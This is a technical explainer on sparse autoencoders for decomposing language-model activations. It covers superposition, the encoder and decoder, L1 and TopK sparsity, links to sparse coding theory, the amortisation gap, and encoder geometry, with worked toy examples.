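# Sparse autoencoders as models that decompose neural network activations

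## What a sparse autoencoder is and what it decomposes

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network that rewrites the internal numbers of a larger neural network as a short sum of reusable parts. The larger network, called the host model, is usually a language model like those behind ChatGPT or Claude, and its weights stay frozen. As it processes text, the host model computes long lists of numbers that are hard to interpret individually. The sparse autoencoder learns a large set of directions, called a dictionary, and expresses each list as a weighted sum of a few of them. The method belongs to mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to explain the behaviour of neural networks by their internal computations. Researchers in the field hope each direction will represent something a person can name, such as Korean text or the Golden Gate Bridge.

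### Activations, layers and the residual stream

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Almost all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers that each update one vector per token. Each of these vectors is an activation. In Pythia-70M, a small open model used in early work on sparse autoencoders, an activation holds 512 numbers, so it is a point in a 512-dimensional space, and we can talk about directions in that space.

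Each layer has two parts. Attention moves information between token positions, while the multilayer perceptron (MLP) transforms the vector at each position on its own. Both parts add their output to the incoming vector instead of replacing it. If one leaves out a normalisation step, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, do, the vector after layer ℓ is

h_ℓ = h_0 + Σ (Attn_k + MLP_k), summed over the layers k = 1 to ℓ,

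where h_0 is the vector that the model assigns to the token at the input. This running total is the residual stream. It is already a sum, but a coarse one, because the output of a single attention or MLP block may carry many pieces of information at once. A sparse autoencoder is an attempt at a finer sum.

Researchers can train sparse autoencoders on activations from different parts of a model. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) decomposed the MLP neuron activations of a one-layer transformer. In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) decomposed the residual stream halfway through Claude 3 Sonnet, a commercial model from Anthropic. They chose the residual stream partly because it is smaller than the MLP layer, so training takes less compute, and chose the middle of the model partly because they expected to find abstract features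 there.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

The obvious unit to examine is the single neuron, which is one coordinate of an activation. This is a reasonable place to start inside an MLP, where a nonlinear function acts on each coordinate separately, so the coordinate axes have a role in the computation. The residual stream has no such special axes. If one rotated them and adjusted the weights to match, the model would compute the same thing.

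Even inside MLPs, many neurons are polysemantic, meaning they respond to several apparently unrelated things. Bricken and colleagues describe a neuron that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. It is hard to tell what the model is processing from the fact that this neuron is active.

The linear representation hypothesis offers a different unit. It starts from features, the properties that a host model is supposed to represent, and claims that each feature corresponds to a direction in activation space. An activation x is then approximately a sum,

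x ≈ Σ α_i φ_i,

where φ_i is the direction of feature i and α_i is its strength on the present input. In a strong version of the hypothesis all concepts have this form, and in a weak version only some do. Barez and colleagues find support for the weak version in the success of linear probes (simple classifiers that read one property from an activation) and in experiments that change a model's behaviour by adding a single direction. They also list counterexamples, among them features that occupy several interacting subspaces, and treat the hypothesis as a useful approximation that holds in some settings. Sparse autoencoders take it on board wholesale, since their decoder can produce nothing except sums of this kind.

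The superposition hypothesis is that a model represents more features than it has dimensions. A space of 512 dimensions has room for only 512 mutually perpendicular directions, so the directions of a larger set of features must overlap. Measuring an activation along one feature's direction therefore also picks up a little of the other features. This interference does limited damage if few features are present at once.

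*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) works through the smallest possible case of superposition. Two features, each either 0 or 1, share a single number h = f₁ − f₂. A decoder takes the positive part of h as the first feature and the negative part as the second. It fails only when both features are present and cancel to zero. If each feature is present independently with probability p, this decoder recovers a share 1 − p/(1 − p) of each feature's variance, or about 99% for p = 0.01. The best linear decoder recovers 50%, however rare the features are. Three directions at 120° to each other in a plane behave similarly. A decoder can recover any single non-negative feature exactly, but three equally strong features add up to zero, which no decoder can distinguish from no features being present. Superposition therefore depends on sparsity and a nonlinear decoder.

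Superposition would explain polysemantic neurons, because with more features than neurons, each neuron has to help represent several features. But neurons can also be polysemantic without superposition. Shi and colleagues point out that if two features lie along perpendicular axes and both are rotated by 45°, every neuron responds to both features even though their directions are still perpendicular. The Alignment Forum post *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* lists this and other cases, such as features that the network does not represent linearly.

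Bricken and colleagues also argue that the training objective of language models can favor polysemantic neurons even without superposition. Their example has a single neuron that is either on or off, and four mutually exclusive features that each predict a different next token. If the neuron is on for only one feature, the average prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, or about 0.82. If it is on for two, which makes it polysemantic, the loss falls to ln 2, or about 0.69.

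Some of the measured polysemanticity may also come from words that have several meanings. Standard metrics count a neuron that responds to both "financial bank" and "river bank" as polysemantic, but *Polysemanticity or Polysemy?* (2026) finds that most neurons shared between two senses of a word encode the word form. Neurons may also be a better basis for features than early work assumed. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons are as sparse a basis for features as sparse autoencoders are.

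Superposition thus remains a hypothesis about large language models. Finding interpretable directions with a sparse autoencoder does not confirm it, because Barez and colleagues note that methods of this type can find such directions even where there is no superposition.

### The encoder, the decoder and the loss

Let x be an activation with d numbers. The sparse autoencoder has m hidden units, the latents, and m is usually larger than d. Its encoder turns the activation into a code z, a list with one value per latent:

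z = ReLU(W_enc(x − b_dec) + b_enc)

Its decoder then rebuilds the activation from the code alone:

x̂ = W_dec z + b_dec

The encoder first subtracts a fixed offset, b_dec, from the activation. For each latent, it then takes the dot product of the result with that latent's encoder vector (a row of W_enc) and adds a bias (an entry of b_enc), which can act as a threshold if it is negative. ReLU sets negative values to zero. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's dictionary direction (a column of W_dec), sums the products and adds b_dec back.

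Each latent has an encoder vector, which determines when the latent is active and how strongly, and a dictionary direction, which determines what it contributes to the reconstruction. In *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models*, Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues (2023) used the same vector for both, reasoning that the direction that detects a feature should be close to the one that defines it. This also halves the memory the autoencoder needs. They saw no loss of performance on the residual stream but some on MLP data. Bricken and colleagues learned the two sets of vectors separately.

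Much of the literature calls the latents "features". This assumes that a given latent matches something the host model represents, which is an open question, so it is safer to keep "latent" and "feature" as separate terms.

Training minimises a loss with two terms:

L = ‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σ |z_i|

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. This term alone is not enough, because a network with twice as many latents as dimensions could reconstruct every activation perfectly without finding any structure. It could simply copy the positive part of each coordinate into one latent and the negative part into another. The second term, the L1 penalty, discourages this by increasing the loss in proportion to the total size of the code. The coefficient λ sets the strength of the penalty.

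Researchers want a code with few non-zero entries. Penalizing a direct count of those entries (the L0) gives gradient-based training no signal, because the count does not change when a latent's value changes slightly. The L1 penalty is a workable substitute, but it has side effects. One is that training can lower the penalty without making the code sparser. Halving all the latent values and doubling the length of all the directions leaves the reconstruction unchanged but halves the penalty. Cunningham and colleagues prevented this by fixing the length of each direction at one. Templeton and colleagues instead multiplied each latent's value by the length of its direction inside the penalty.

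Another side effect is shrinkage. Because the penalty grows with the size of a latent's value, the trained encoder tends to report values that are too small. Researchers have proposed several remedies, among them the Gated and JumpReLU encoders. The simplest is TopK, which drops the penalty altogether:

z = TopK(W_enc(x − b_dec))

Here the encoder keeps the k largest entries and sets the rest to zero. The user chooses the sparsity directly instead of searching for a suitable λ, and the remaining values do not shrink. According to Barez and colleagues, published choices of k commonly range from 32 to 150.

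### From stored activations to readable latents

To train a sparse autoencoder, researchers first run the frozen host model over a large body of text and store the activations from one site. Bricken and colleagues collected 8 billion activations from an MLP with 512 neurons and used them to train dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 directions.

Training on the stored vectors is ordinary machine learning. At each step, the program draws a batch of activations, computes their codes and reconstructions, measures the loss, and adjusts the encoder and decoder to lower it. The main complication is that some latents stop responding to any input. Bricken and colleagues periodically checked for these dead latents and reset their encoder vectors to match activations that the autoencoder was reconstructing poorly. The share of dead latents grows with the autoencoder's size. In the three autoencoders that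 Templeton and colleagues trained, with roughly 1, 4 and 34 million latents, about 2%, 35% and 65% of the latents were dead at the end of training.

The latents of a trained sparse autoencoder have no labels. To find out what a latent responds to, researchers run many texts through the host model and the encoder and collect the passages on which the latent's value is highest. A person or another language model then writes a description. Cunningham and colleagues scored such descriptions by having a language model use them to predict the latent's values on further text, then measuring the correlation between predicted and actual values. Among the first five latents of one dictionary, GPT-4 described one as responding to the letter W and words that begin with it, and the description scored 0.55. The description of another, "actions performed by a subject or object", scored −0.11, so it was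 useless for predicting that latent's values.

Latents are named only after training, and the training activations aren't labeled with the properties of the text they came from. The loss has no term for interpretability, so a latent can be useful for reconstruction but mean nothing to a human reader. The standard loss also doesn't depend on the host model's output, so a direction that accounts for a lot of variance gets a place in the dictionary whether or not later layers use it.

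Training ignores a direction's effect on the output, so researchers can measure that effect afterwards as an independent check, which Bricken and colleagues saw as an advantage. But a low loss doesn't guarantee that a direction is meaningful or that the model uses it. Templeton and colleagues found that, given a sensible λ, dictionaries with a low loss tended to give interpretable latents, but they called the loss an imperfect measure and had no better one.

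### An example in two dimensions

Suppose activations have two coordinates and the dictionary holds three directions, each of length one: (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). All biases are zero. The host model produces the activation (1.2, 1.6).

We can rebuild it exactly by adding 1.2 times the first direction to 1.6 times the second, which is the code (1.2, 1.6, 0), or by taking 2 times the third direction, which is the code (0, 0, 2). Every mixture in between is also exact, with code (1.2 − 0.6t, 1.6 − 0.8t, t) for t from 0 to 2. When there are more directions than dimensions, reconstruction error alone cannot determine which code is right.

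The penalty favors the code that uses only the third direction. The entries in these codes sum to 2.8 − 0.4t, which falls from 2.8 for the first code to 2 for this one, which also has the fewest non-zero entries. Shrinkage also occurs here. With λ = 0.2, the code (0, 0, 1.9) has the lowest loss, because lowering the third entry from 2 to 1.9 reduces the penalty by 0.02 and adds only 0.01 of reconstruction error.

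The encoder has to produce the best code in a single pass. If its three vectors equal the three dictionary directions, their dot products with the activation (1.2, 1.6) are 1.2, 1.6 and 2. ReLU leaves these unchanged because they are all positive, and the decoder returns (2.4, 3.2), which is twice the activation. The same content is counted twice because the directions overlap. A top-1 encoder, which keeps only the largest entry, returns (0, 0, 2), and the decoder then reconstructs the activation exactly.

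A ReLU encoder can produce the same code if its vectors differ from the dictionary directions. If the encoder vectors for the first two latents are (1, −0.75) and (−4/3, 1), their dot products with this activation are both zero, so only the third latent is active. This is one reason to learn the encoder and decoder separately.

Top-1 cannot exactly reconstruct an activation that needs more than one latent. For the activation (1, 1), the dot products are 1, 1 and 1.4, so the encoder returns (0, 0, 1.4) and the decoder gives (0.84, 1.12). An exact code would set the first two latents to 1 and the third to 0.

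No encoder can determine from an activation vector alone which features the host model added to produce it. The model could build (1.2, 1.6) from two separate features, one along (1, 0) and one along (0, 1), or from a single feature along (0.6, 0.8). The sparsest code is (0, 0, 2) in both cases, so if the model had combined two features, the autoencoder would activate one latent for their sum and the latents for the two features themselves would be zero. Training on many activations helps to some extent, because it keeps the third direction only if that direction lowers the average loss. But the third direction could also lower the loss if the two features often occur together in the same proportion.

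### Where the method came from

The components of sparse autoencoders all existed before researchers applied them to large language models. Bruno Olshausen and David Field decomposed natural images into sparse sums of learned patterns in 1996, and Barez and colleagues trace today's method to that work and to decades of later sparse coding research, including autoencoders with a sparsity penalty. Sparse coding itself runs a separate optimisation to find the code for each input, whereas an autoencoder learns one function that predicts the code for any input.

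Researchers first applied the approach to language using word vectors, the fixed lists of numbers that earlier systems assigned to words. Sanjeev Arora and colleagues treated the vector of an ambiguous word as a sum of vectors for its senses, and used sparse coding to separate them. In 2021, Yun and colleagues applied sparse dictionary learning to hidden states from all layers of a transformer's residual stream at once.

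The current line of work began after researchers at Anthropic studied superposition in toy models in 2022. Later that year, Lee Sharkey and colleagues proposed in an interim report using sparse autoencoders to take features out of superposition. They showed on artificial data that reconstruction with an L1 penalty can recover the features that generated the data. Cunningham and colleagues built on the report in 2023 by training sparse autoencoders on activations from Pythia-70M and Pythia-410M.

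Bricken and colleagues published their study of a one-layer transformer in October 2023. After trying several classic dictionary-learning methods, they chose the autoencoder because it scales to billions of activations and because its encoder is weak, with only one linear map and a ReLU. A stronger algorithm might extract features that the transformer itself cannot recover from its activations, whereas this encoder resembles the transformer's own MLP layers. *A Survey on Sparse Autoencoders* (Shu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) recounts how Anthropic and OpenAI scaled the method to Claude 3 Sonnet and GPT-4 in 2024, and how other groups soon applied it to open models such as Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1.

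The growth in scale did not settle whether a sparse autoencoder's dictionary and sparse codes are the host model's own parts or one convenient description of its activations. Bricken and colleagues had raised this issue at the start. They took no firm position on whether models are fundamentally made of features, although finding similar latents in different models inclined them to think that features have some existence beyond a single model. Reconstruction cannot decide the question because several codes can rebuild the same activation equally well, as the two-dimensional example shows.

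## Theory: sparse coding with a learned encoder

### The sparse coding problem

Sparse autoencoders approximate sparse coding. In the form that Olshausen and Field gave it, this method starts from a set of vectors x_1, …, x_n and looks for a dictionary together with a sparse code for each vector. Let D be the matrix whose columns are the dictionary directions (the W_dec of a sparse autoencoder), and leave out the offset b_dec for simplicity. The task is to choose D and the codes z_1, …, z_n to minimise

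Σ_i ( ‖x_i − D z_i‖² + λ ‖z_i‖₁ ),

where ‖z‖₁ is the sum of the absolute values of the entries of z, and every column of D has length one. The loss is the same as for a sparse autoencoder, but there is no encoder. Each code is a list of m free numbers, and an algorithm can set them to whatever values make the loss smallest.

Most sparse coding algorithms alternate between two steps, which Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) write out in *From superposition to sparse codes*. The sparse inference step fixes the dictionary and finds the best code for each activation. The dictionary learning step fixes the codes and changes the dictionary's directions to lower the squared error, keeping each direction's length at one.

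A standard method for sparse inference is the iterative shrinkage-thresholding algorithm, or ISTA. It starts with a code of zeros and updates it repeatedly. If the entries cannot be negative, one update is

z ← ReLU( z + 2η Dᵀ(x − Dz) − ηλ ),

where η is a small step size. The vector x − Dz is the part of the activation that the current code fails to reconstruct. Multiplying it by Dᵀ takes its dot product with every dictionary direction, so an entry grows if its direction points towards what is still missing. The update then subtracts ηλ from every entry, and ReLU sets negative entries to zero. A faster variant, FISTA, adds momentum by starting each update from a point slightly beyond the latest code, in the direction of the last change.

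The two-dimensional example from the previous section has directions (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), the activation (1.2, 1.6) and λ = 0.2. With η = 0.25, the first ISTA update gives the code (0.55, 0.75, 0.95). This reconstructs (1.12, 1.51), which is close to the activation, but it uses all three directions. Later updates slowly shrink the first two entries and increase the third. After about 100 updates the code settles at (0, 0, 1.9), the best code from that example.

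With the dictionary fixed, the L1 problem is convex, so ISTA cannot get stuck in a poor local minimum. Klindt and colleagues describe sparse inference as NP-hard, but that applies to the version that directly limits the number of non-zero entries. The practical obstacle is the amount of computation, because ISTA has to infer the codes again each time the dictionary changes and run the whole optimisation for every new activation to be analysed.

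Sparse coding gave readable results where it was practical to run. Klindt and colleagues describe a 2015 test by Faruqui and colleagues, in which people had to spot the word that did not belong in a list. They succeeded 57% of the time when the lists came from the raw dimensions of word vectors and 71% of the time when they came from sparse codes.

### One forward pass in place of the optimisation

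A sparse autoencoder keeps the linear decoder of sparse coding but replaces the inner optimisation with a single pass through an encoder f. *Projecting Assumptions* (Hindupur, Lubana et al., 2025) describes this as the sparse coding problem with an extra constraint, z = f(x). The constraint can only shrink the set of available codes, so a sparse autoencoder can do no better than sparse coding on the same loss. However, computing a code takes only one matrix multiplication and a nonlinearity.

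Statisticians call the use of a learned encoder amortised inference, because the computation needed to train the encoder is spread over all the inputs it later processes. The amortisation gap is the resulting loss in code quality.

The ISTA update shows where the gap comes from. If the code starts at zero, the first update is z = ReLU(2η Dᵀx − ηλ). This is a ReLU encoder whose encoder vectors are proportional to the dictionary directions and whose biases are all −ηλ. Later updates subtract Dz from the activation, so each latent responds only to the part that the other latents have not reconstructed. A one-pass encoder cannot make this correction and can compensate only through its choice of encoder vectors.

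Karol Gregor and Yann LeCun proposed a method in 2010 that lies between the two. Their learned ISTA, or LISTA, runs a small, fixed number of updates of the form

z ← ReLU( A x + B z − θ ),

where training sets A, B and θ. ISTA has the same form with A = 2ηDᵀ, B = I − 2ηDᵀD and θ = ηλ. LISTA is still amortised, since it learns from a training set and takes a fixed number of steps, but the matrix B allows active latents to suppress one another. In *Stop Probing, Start Coding*, Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues (2026) point out a further difference: LISTA takes the dictionary as given, whereas a sparse autoencoder learns its dictionary and its encoder together.

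One can also train a sparse autoencoder as usual, discard its encoder, and use optimisation to find the sparse code for each new activation with the learned dictionary held fixed. This inference-time optimisation removes the amortisation gap for that dictionary, but it cannot correct distortions in the dictionary caused by training with a weak encoder.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues expect the gap to widen when inputs change, because the encoder's weights reflect which features occurred together in training, while a separate optimisation for each input uses only the activation and the dictionary. In their experiments, however, they trace most of the failure on new combinations of features to the learned dictionary.

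### The loss as a probabilistic model

The sparse coding loss also follows from a simple model of how activations arise. Suppose that x = Dz + ε, where ε is Gaussian noise with variance σ² in each coordinate. Suppose also that the latent values are independent of one another, with a probability density proportional to exp(−|z_j|/b). This density peaks at zero and has heavier tails than a Gaussian, so most values are small and a few are large. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a code given the activation is proportional to p(x | z) p(z), and therefore

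−log p(z | x) = ‖x − Dz‖² / 2σ² + ‖z‖₁ / b + constant.

Multiplying by 2σ² gives the sparse coding loss with λ = 2σ²/b. The code with the lowest loss is thus the most probable code given the activation, which is the maximum a posteriori (MAP) estimate. The formula also gives λ a meaning: the penalty should be larger if the activations are noisier or if typical latent values are smaller. (A variational autoencoder would estimate a whole distribution over codes instead of this single best one.)

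In *Priors in Time*, Lubana, Rager and colleagues (2026) use this reading to expose an assumption about text. The loss for a text with T tokens is the sum of the losses for the individual tokens. A sum of log probabilities is the log of a product, so the prior on the codes is

p(z_1, …, z_T) = p(z_1) · p(z_2) · … · p(z_T).

In this model, the codes at different tokens are independent draws from one distribution, so the number of active latents has the same distribution at every token position.

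Language model activations look quite different. Lubana and colleagues examined Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B on a large collection of texts and estimated the intrinsic dimension of the activations at each position, which is roughly the number of independent ways in which they vary. The researchers found that this dimension rises steadily along the text, and that the 500 preceding activations account for up to 80% of the variance of the current one. By comparison, 500 random directions in Llama's 4,096-dimensional space would on average capture 12% of any given vector.

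Mencattini, Nikolaou and colleagues (2026) make the corresponding argument about images in *The Independence Prior of SAEs Fragments Visual Concepts*. Vision transformers divide an image into patches and compute one activation for each. Shuffling the patches and their codes in the same way does not change a sparse autoencoder's loss, so the loss does not favour codes that form coherent regions. But patches depend on their neighbours. In DINOv2, a widely used vision model, a patch's neighbours explain more of its activation than the same number of random patches from the same image.

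The resulting codes may still be correct despite this dependence. The prior is only one part of the loss, and attention has already mixed information from other tokens or patches into each activation, so neighbouring codes can be strongly related anyway. But when several codes reconstruct an activation about equally well, the standard loss does not favour the one that fits its surroundings.

Both groups propose autoencoders with a different prior. Lubana and colleagues' Temporal SAE splits each code into two parts. An attention layer computes a predictable part from the preceding activations, and an ordinary encoder computes a novel part from the remainder. The independence assumption applies only to the novel part. On Gemma-2-2B, the Temporal SAE's reconstruction error was close to that of standard autoencoders. Its predictable codes had a similarity of 0.75 to the slowly changing component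 of the activations, compared with 0.35 to 0.37 for standard codes. Clustering the predictable codes for a children's story grouped tokens by event, while clustering standard codes tended to group all the "and"s together.

The comparison is not quite even, because similar error doesn't mean similar overall sparsity. The sparsity penalty applies only to the novel part, and the predictable part supplied 74% to 81% of the size of the reconstruction.

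The Spatial-SAE of Mencattini and colleagues splits the code of each patch into a smooth part and a local part. Its loss penalises differences between neighbouring smooth codes and encourages contrast between neighbouring local codes. They tested it on DINOv2 by finding the best latent for each labelled class of object or surface and dividing its detection score by that of a linear probe. For TopK encoders, this ratio rose from 57.5% to 65.4%. On artificial data with known features, the Spatial-SAE recovered the features better than its standard counterpart in 96% of comparisons. These data favoured the method because they were designed to contain spatially smooth features, although the generator did not follow the method's prior exactly.

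But reconstruction on DINOv2 was worse than the standard TopK autoencoder's, with a gap in explained variance that ranged from 0.11 for the smoothest patterns to 0.37 for the finest. Whether this trade-off is good depends on whether the fine detail matters to the host model, which neither loss measures.

### When the data determine the code and the dictionary

Sparse coding can recover the host model's features only if the activations determine them. One question is whether a known dictionary determines the code of an activation, and a separate question is whether a set of activations determines the dictionary.

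If the dictionary D is known and its spark is greater than 2k, each activation has at most one code with k or fewer non-zero entries. The spark is the size of the smallest linearly dependent set of dictionary directions. If two different codes z and z′, each with at most k non-zero entries, gave the same activation, then D(z − z′) = 0. Since z − z′ has at most 2k non-zero entries, some set of at most 2k directions would be linearly dependent, which is impossible when the spark is greater than 2k.

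In the two-dimensional example, any two of the three directions are linearly independent but all three together are not, so the spark is 3. A code with one active latent is therefore unique, but a code with two need not be. In general, any d + 1 vectors in d dimensions are linearly dependent, so the spark is at most d + 1 and the uniqueness condition can hold only for k up to d/2.

The spark is usually intractable to compute, and it doesn't show how much a little noise will disturb the code. The restricted isometry property is a stronger condition that covers noise. It requires that

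(1 − δ) ‖h‖² ≤ ‖Dh‖² ≤ (1 + δ) ‖h‖²

for every vector h with at most 2k non-zero entries. In other words, D must roughly preserve the distances between sparse codes. Any δ below 1 makes k-sparse codes unique. If δ is small enough, minimising the L1 penalty also finds them; a well-known result by Emmanuel Candès from 2008 requires δ < √2 − 1, or about 0.41.

Random dictionaries satisfy the condition with high probability if d is at least on the order of k ln(m/k). Trained dictionaries are not random, and one pair of similar directions is enough to violate the condition. If two directions have cosine similarity c, the vector h with entries 1 and −1 for that pair and 0 elsewhere gives ‖Dh‖² = 2 − 2c while ‖h‖² = 2, so δ is at least c. Candès's guarantee therefore does not cover a dictionary that contains a pair with a similarity of 0.9.

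Barin-Pacela and colleagues use these bounds to distinguish the claim that activations are linear combinations of features from the claim that a linear function can recover those features. With m = 1,000,000 features, of which k = 100 are active at once, nonlinear recovery needs about k ln(m/k) = 100 × ln(10,000) ≈ 920 dimensions. For linear recovery with a bounded error, they cite a lower bound by Garg and colleagues (2026) that grows as (k²/ln k) × ln(m/k), which comes to about 20,000 dimensions. The 4,096 dimensions of a typical language model fall between the two.

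Both figures come from setting the unknown constants in the bounds to 1. If the constant in the first bound were 5, nonlinear recovery would need 4,600 dimensions, and a model with 4,096 would have too few. The contrast between growth in k and growth in k² is more reliable than either number. The k² comes from the worst case, in which the active features all interfere with some other feature in the same direction. For a random set of active features, much of the interference cancels.

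Determining the dictionary itself is harder. Without sparsity it is impossible, because for any invertible matrix M, the dictionary DM with codes M⁻¹z gives the same activations as D with codes z. Sparsity rules out most of these alternatives, since M⁻¹z is usually dense. It cannot rule out reordering or rescaling the directions, so identifiability means recovery only up to order and scale.

Barin-Pacela and colleagues cite results by Hillar and Sommer (2015) and by Gribonval and colleagues (2014) that the dictionary is identifiable if the codes are sparse and varied enough. Variety matters because one direction can represent two features that always occur together in the same proportion, as in the two-dimensional example.

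These results assume that activations are sparse sums of fixed directions, and they describe ideal solutions that training may not find. Different sparse autoencoders do not always find the same features, although the theory predicts that they should. Klindt and colleagues suggest that imperfect optimisation and inference may explain this discrepancy.

### What a one-pass encoder cannot recover

Even with the right dictionary and a uniquely determined code, the usual encoder cannot recover every code exactly. O'Neill, Gumran and Klindt (2024) prove this in *Compute Optimal Inference and Provable Amortisation Gap in Sparse Autoencoders*. Suppose that N features produce the activation x = Ds, where x has d dimensions and d < N. The true code s can be any non-negative vector with at most K non-zero entries, where K is at least 2. An encoder with matrix E and biases b computes ReLU(EDs + b).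 Let G = ED, and suppose for contradiction that the encoder returns s exactly for every allowed s.

1. G first maps N numbers to d numbers and then back to N, so its rank is at most d, which is less than N.
2. Let only feature i be active, with strength a. Returning the right value requires G_ii a + b_i = a. For this to hold at two different strengths, G_ii must be 1 and b_i must be 0.
3. Now let feature j be active as well, with strength 1. The value for feature i before the ReLU becomes a + G_ij, but the correct value is still a. So G_ij must be 0.
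4. The same argument applies to every pair of features. G is therefore the identity matrix, whose rank is N. This contradicts step 1, so no such encoder exists.

O'Neill and colleagues' own version allows negative strengths and requires recovery only up to sign. The steps above use only the values of active latents, so they also rule out exact recovery by JumpReLU and TopK encoders, which don't change the values they keep.

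The three directions at 120° from the previous section show the problem when the encoder vectors equal the dictionary directions. If only the first feature is active, with strength 1, the dot products are 1, −½ and −½, and ReLU returns the correct code (1, 0, 0). If the first two features are both active with strength 1, the dot products are ½, ½ and −1, and the encoder returns (½, ½, 0) instead of (1, 1, 0). Doubling the encoder vectors would correct the second case, but the first would then return (2, 0, 0). Sparse inference can recover both codes, because in each case the correct code is the only non-negative one with at most two active latents that reconstructs the activation exactly.

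Earlier theoretical work, including results by Rangamani and colleagues (2018) and Nguyen and colleagues (2019), had reached more favorable conclusions about one-layer autoencoders. O'Neill and colleagues reply that those results concern a different kind of recovery. The earlier results show that the encoder finds the active features with high probability if it starts close to the true dictionary or if codes come from a particular random distribution. The impossibility theorem is about recovering every possible code exactly, and it does not establish how large the errors are on typical activations.

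A rough calculation suggests that these errors can be modest. Suppose a million features have random directions in 4,096 dimensions, a random 100 of them are active at strength 1, and the encoder vectors equal the feature directions. The interference on each latent then has a standard deviation of about √(100/4,096) ≈ 0.16. With a threshold of 0.7, the encoder would miss about 3 of the 100 active features and wrongly activate about 4 of the others. Its estimates of the active features' strengths would typically be off by about 0.16. Real features differ in strength, and related ones may have similar directions and occur together, so real errors are likely to be larger.

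The theorem doesn't apply to encoders with several layers, so a more powerful encoder could reduce the gap. Bricken and colleagues argue for a weak encoder, but O'Neill and colleagues consider this argument too restrictive, since the activations themselves result from many rounds of attention and MLP computation. The disagreement is partly about the goal. An encoder that resembles a single MLP layer suits finding what the next layer can read directly, but may not suit finding everything that an activation contains.

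### The geometry that each encoder assumes

The choice of nonlinearity also affects which concepts a single latent can isolate. Hindupur and colleagues observe that common nonlinearities are projections or combinations of projections. A projection replaces a vector with the nearest point in some allowed set. For ReLU, the set contains all vectors without negative entries. For TopK, it contains those that also have at most k non-zero entries. The allowed set and the encoder vectors together determine the region of activation space in which each latent is active. A latent can be specific to a concept only if that region fits the concept's activations.

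A ReLU latent is active on one side of a flat boundary, where w·x + b > 0. JumpReLU shifts the boundary but keeps it flat. With TopK, a latent is active only if its value is among the k largest. Moving an activation directly away from the offset b_dec multiplies all the values by the same factor, which preserves their order, so the regions where latents are active are cones or pyramids with their tips at b_dec. TopK can therefore separate concepts by angle but not by distance along the same direction. It also uses the same number of latents for simple and complex concepts.

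| Encoder | Region where a latent is active | Assumption about concepts |
|---|---|---|
| ReLU, JumpReLU | One side of a flat boundary | A flat boundary separates each concept from the rest |
| TopK | Pyramids with a common tip | Concepts differ in angle and need equally many latents |
| SpaDE | A region around a learned point | Concepts lie at a distance from one another |

Hindupur and colleagues designed the SpaDE encoder to relax the assumptions of the other three encoders. SpaDE compares the activation with a set of learned points and gives weight to the nearest ones. The weights add up to one, most of them are zero, and the number of non-zero weights can vary from input to input.

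"Projecting Assumptions: The Duality Between Sparse Autoencoders and Concept Geometry" tested ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK and SpaDE encoders on artificial clusters, each standing for a concept. In the first data set, which had two dimensions, no straight line could separate some clusters near the origin from the rest. Each latent's F1 score measured how well it detected a cluster, with 1 meaning perfect precision and recall. The best ReLU and JumpReLU latents reached 1 on a separable cluster but no more than 0.5 on an inseparable one, whereas SpaDE reached 1 on both. The second data set had clusters with 6 to 126 intrinsic dimensions. TopK explained 80% of a cluster's variance only when k exceeded the cluster's dimension, while the other encoders adapted the number of active latents to the cluster.

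On DINOv2 activations from ten classes of images, SpaDE again had the most specific latents, with perfect scores for a few classes such as French horns and gas pumps. But in these tests each concept is a cluster that excludes all others, whereas under the linear representation hypothesis, features add up within one activation. An encoder that detects clusters well may therefore not be good at separating features that are added together. Hindupur and colleagues acknowledge the restriction to mutually exclusive concepts and present SpaDE as an illustration, not as the best encoder overall.

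SpaDE also changes what the decoder can produce. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (2026) distinguishes methods that treat concepts as directions from methods that treat them as points. Sums of directions with non-negative weights fill an unbounded cone, while weighted averages of points stay inside a bounded shape with those points as corners. Both kinds of dictionary can reconstruct the same curved set of activations, but a direction represents an axis along which activations vary, while a point represents a particular location on the curve.

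### Why the best reconstruction can mix concepts

Even if the encoder is ideal and every concept has its own direction, the best dictionary may contain polysemantic directions, as Mencattini, Montagna and Locatello (2026) argue in *The Rate-Distortion-Polysemanticity Tradeoff in SAEs*. In their simplest example, three concepts i, j and k are each either present or absent, and their directions are perpendicular and of length one. The autoencoder has only two latents, which may both be active at once.

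If it gives one latent to j and one to k, it makes an error of 1 whenever i is present, so its average error is P(i). Alternatively, it can merge i and j into one latent that always adds both directions. It then makes an error of 1 whenever exactly one of the two is present. Comparing the two averages, the merged latent is better exactly when

P(i and j) > P(j without i).

Merging therefore reduces the error if j occurs with i more than half the time. Suppose i and j occur together in 6% of activations and each occurs without the other in 2%, while k occurs in 10%. The best dictionary without merging has an error of 0.08 and the merged one has an error of 0.04, so training that works perfectly would produce the polysemantic latent.

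Limiting the number of active latents has a similar effect, because one merged latent can reconstruct a pair of concepts that would otherwise need two latents. Feature splitting can arise in the same way, with one latent for the pair and another for one of the concepts alone.

Mencattini and colleagues stress that the cause is joint occurrence, not correlation. If i is present 60% of the time and independent of j, merging is still beneficial. The distinction matters less for rare concepts, because if i occurs in 1% of activations overall but in more than half of those that contain j, the two are strongly correlated.

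The general trade-off needs no special assumptions. Requiring a dictionary to be less polysemantic removes some candidates, and the best remaining one cannot have a lower error at the same sparsity than the best candidate overall. The error may not increase, though. The result that co-occurrence determines the size of the increase relies on a toy model in which concept directions are perpendicular and each latent adds a whole number of concepts at full strength. Perpendicular directions exclude superposition, which sparse autoencoders are supposed to deal with. Merging concepts in this model would also bring no benefit if the autoencoder had a latent for every concept and no tight limit on active latents.

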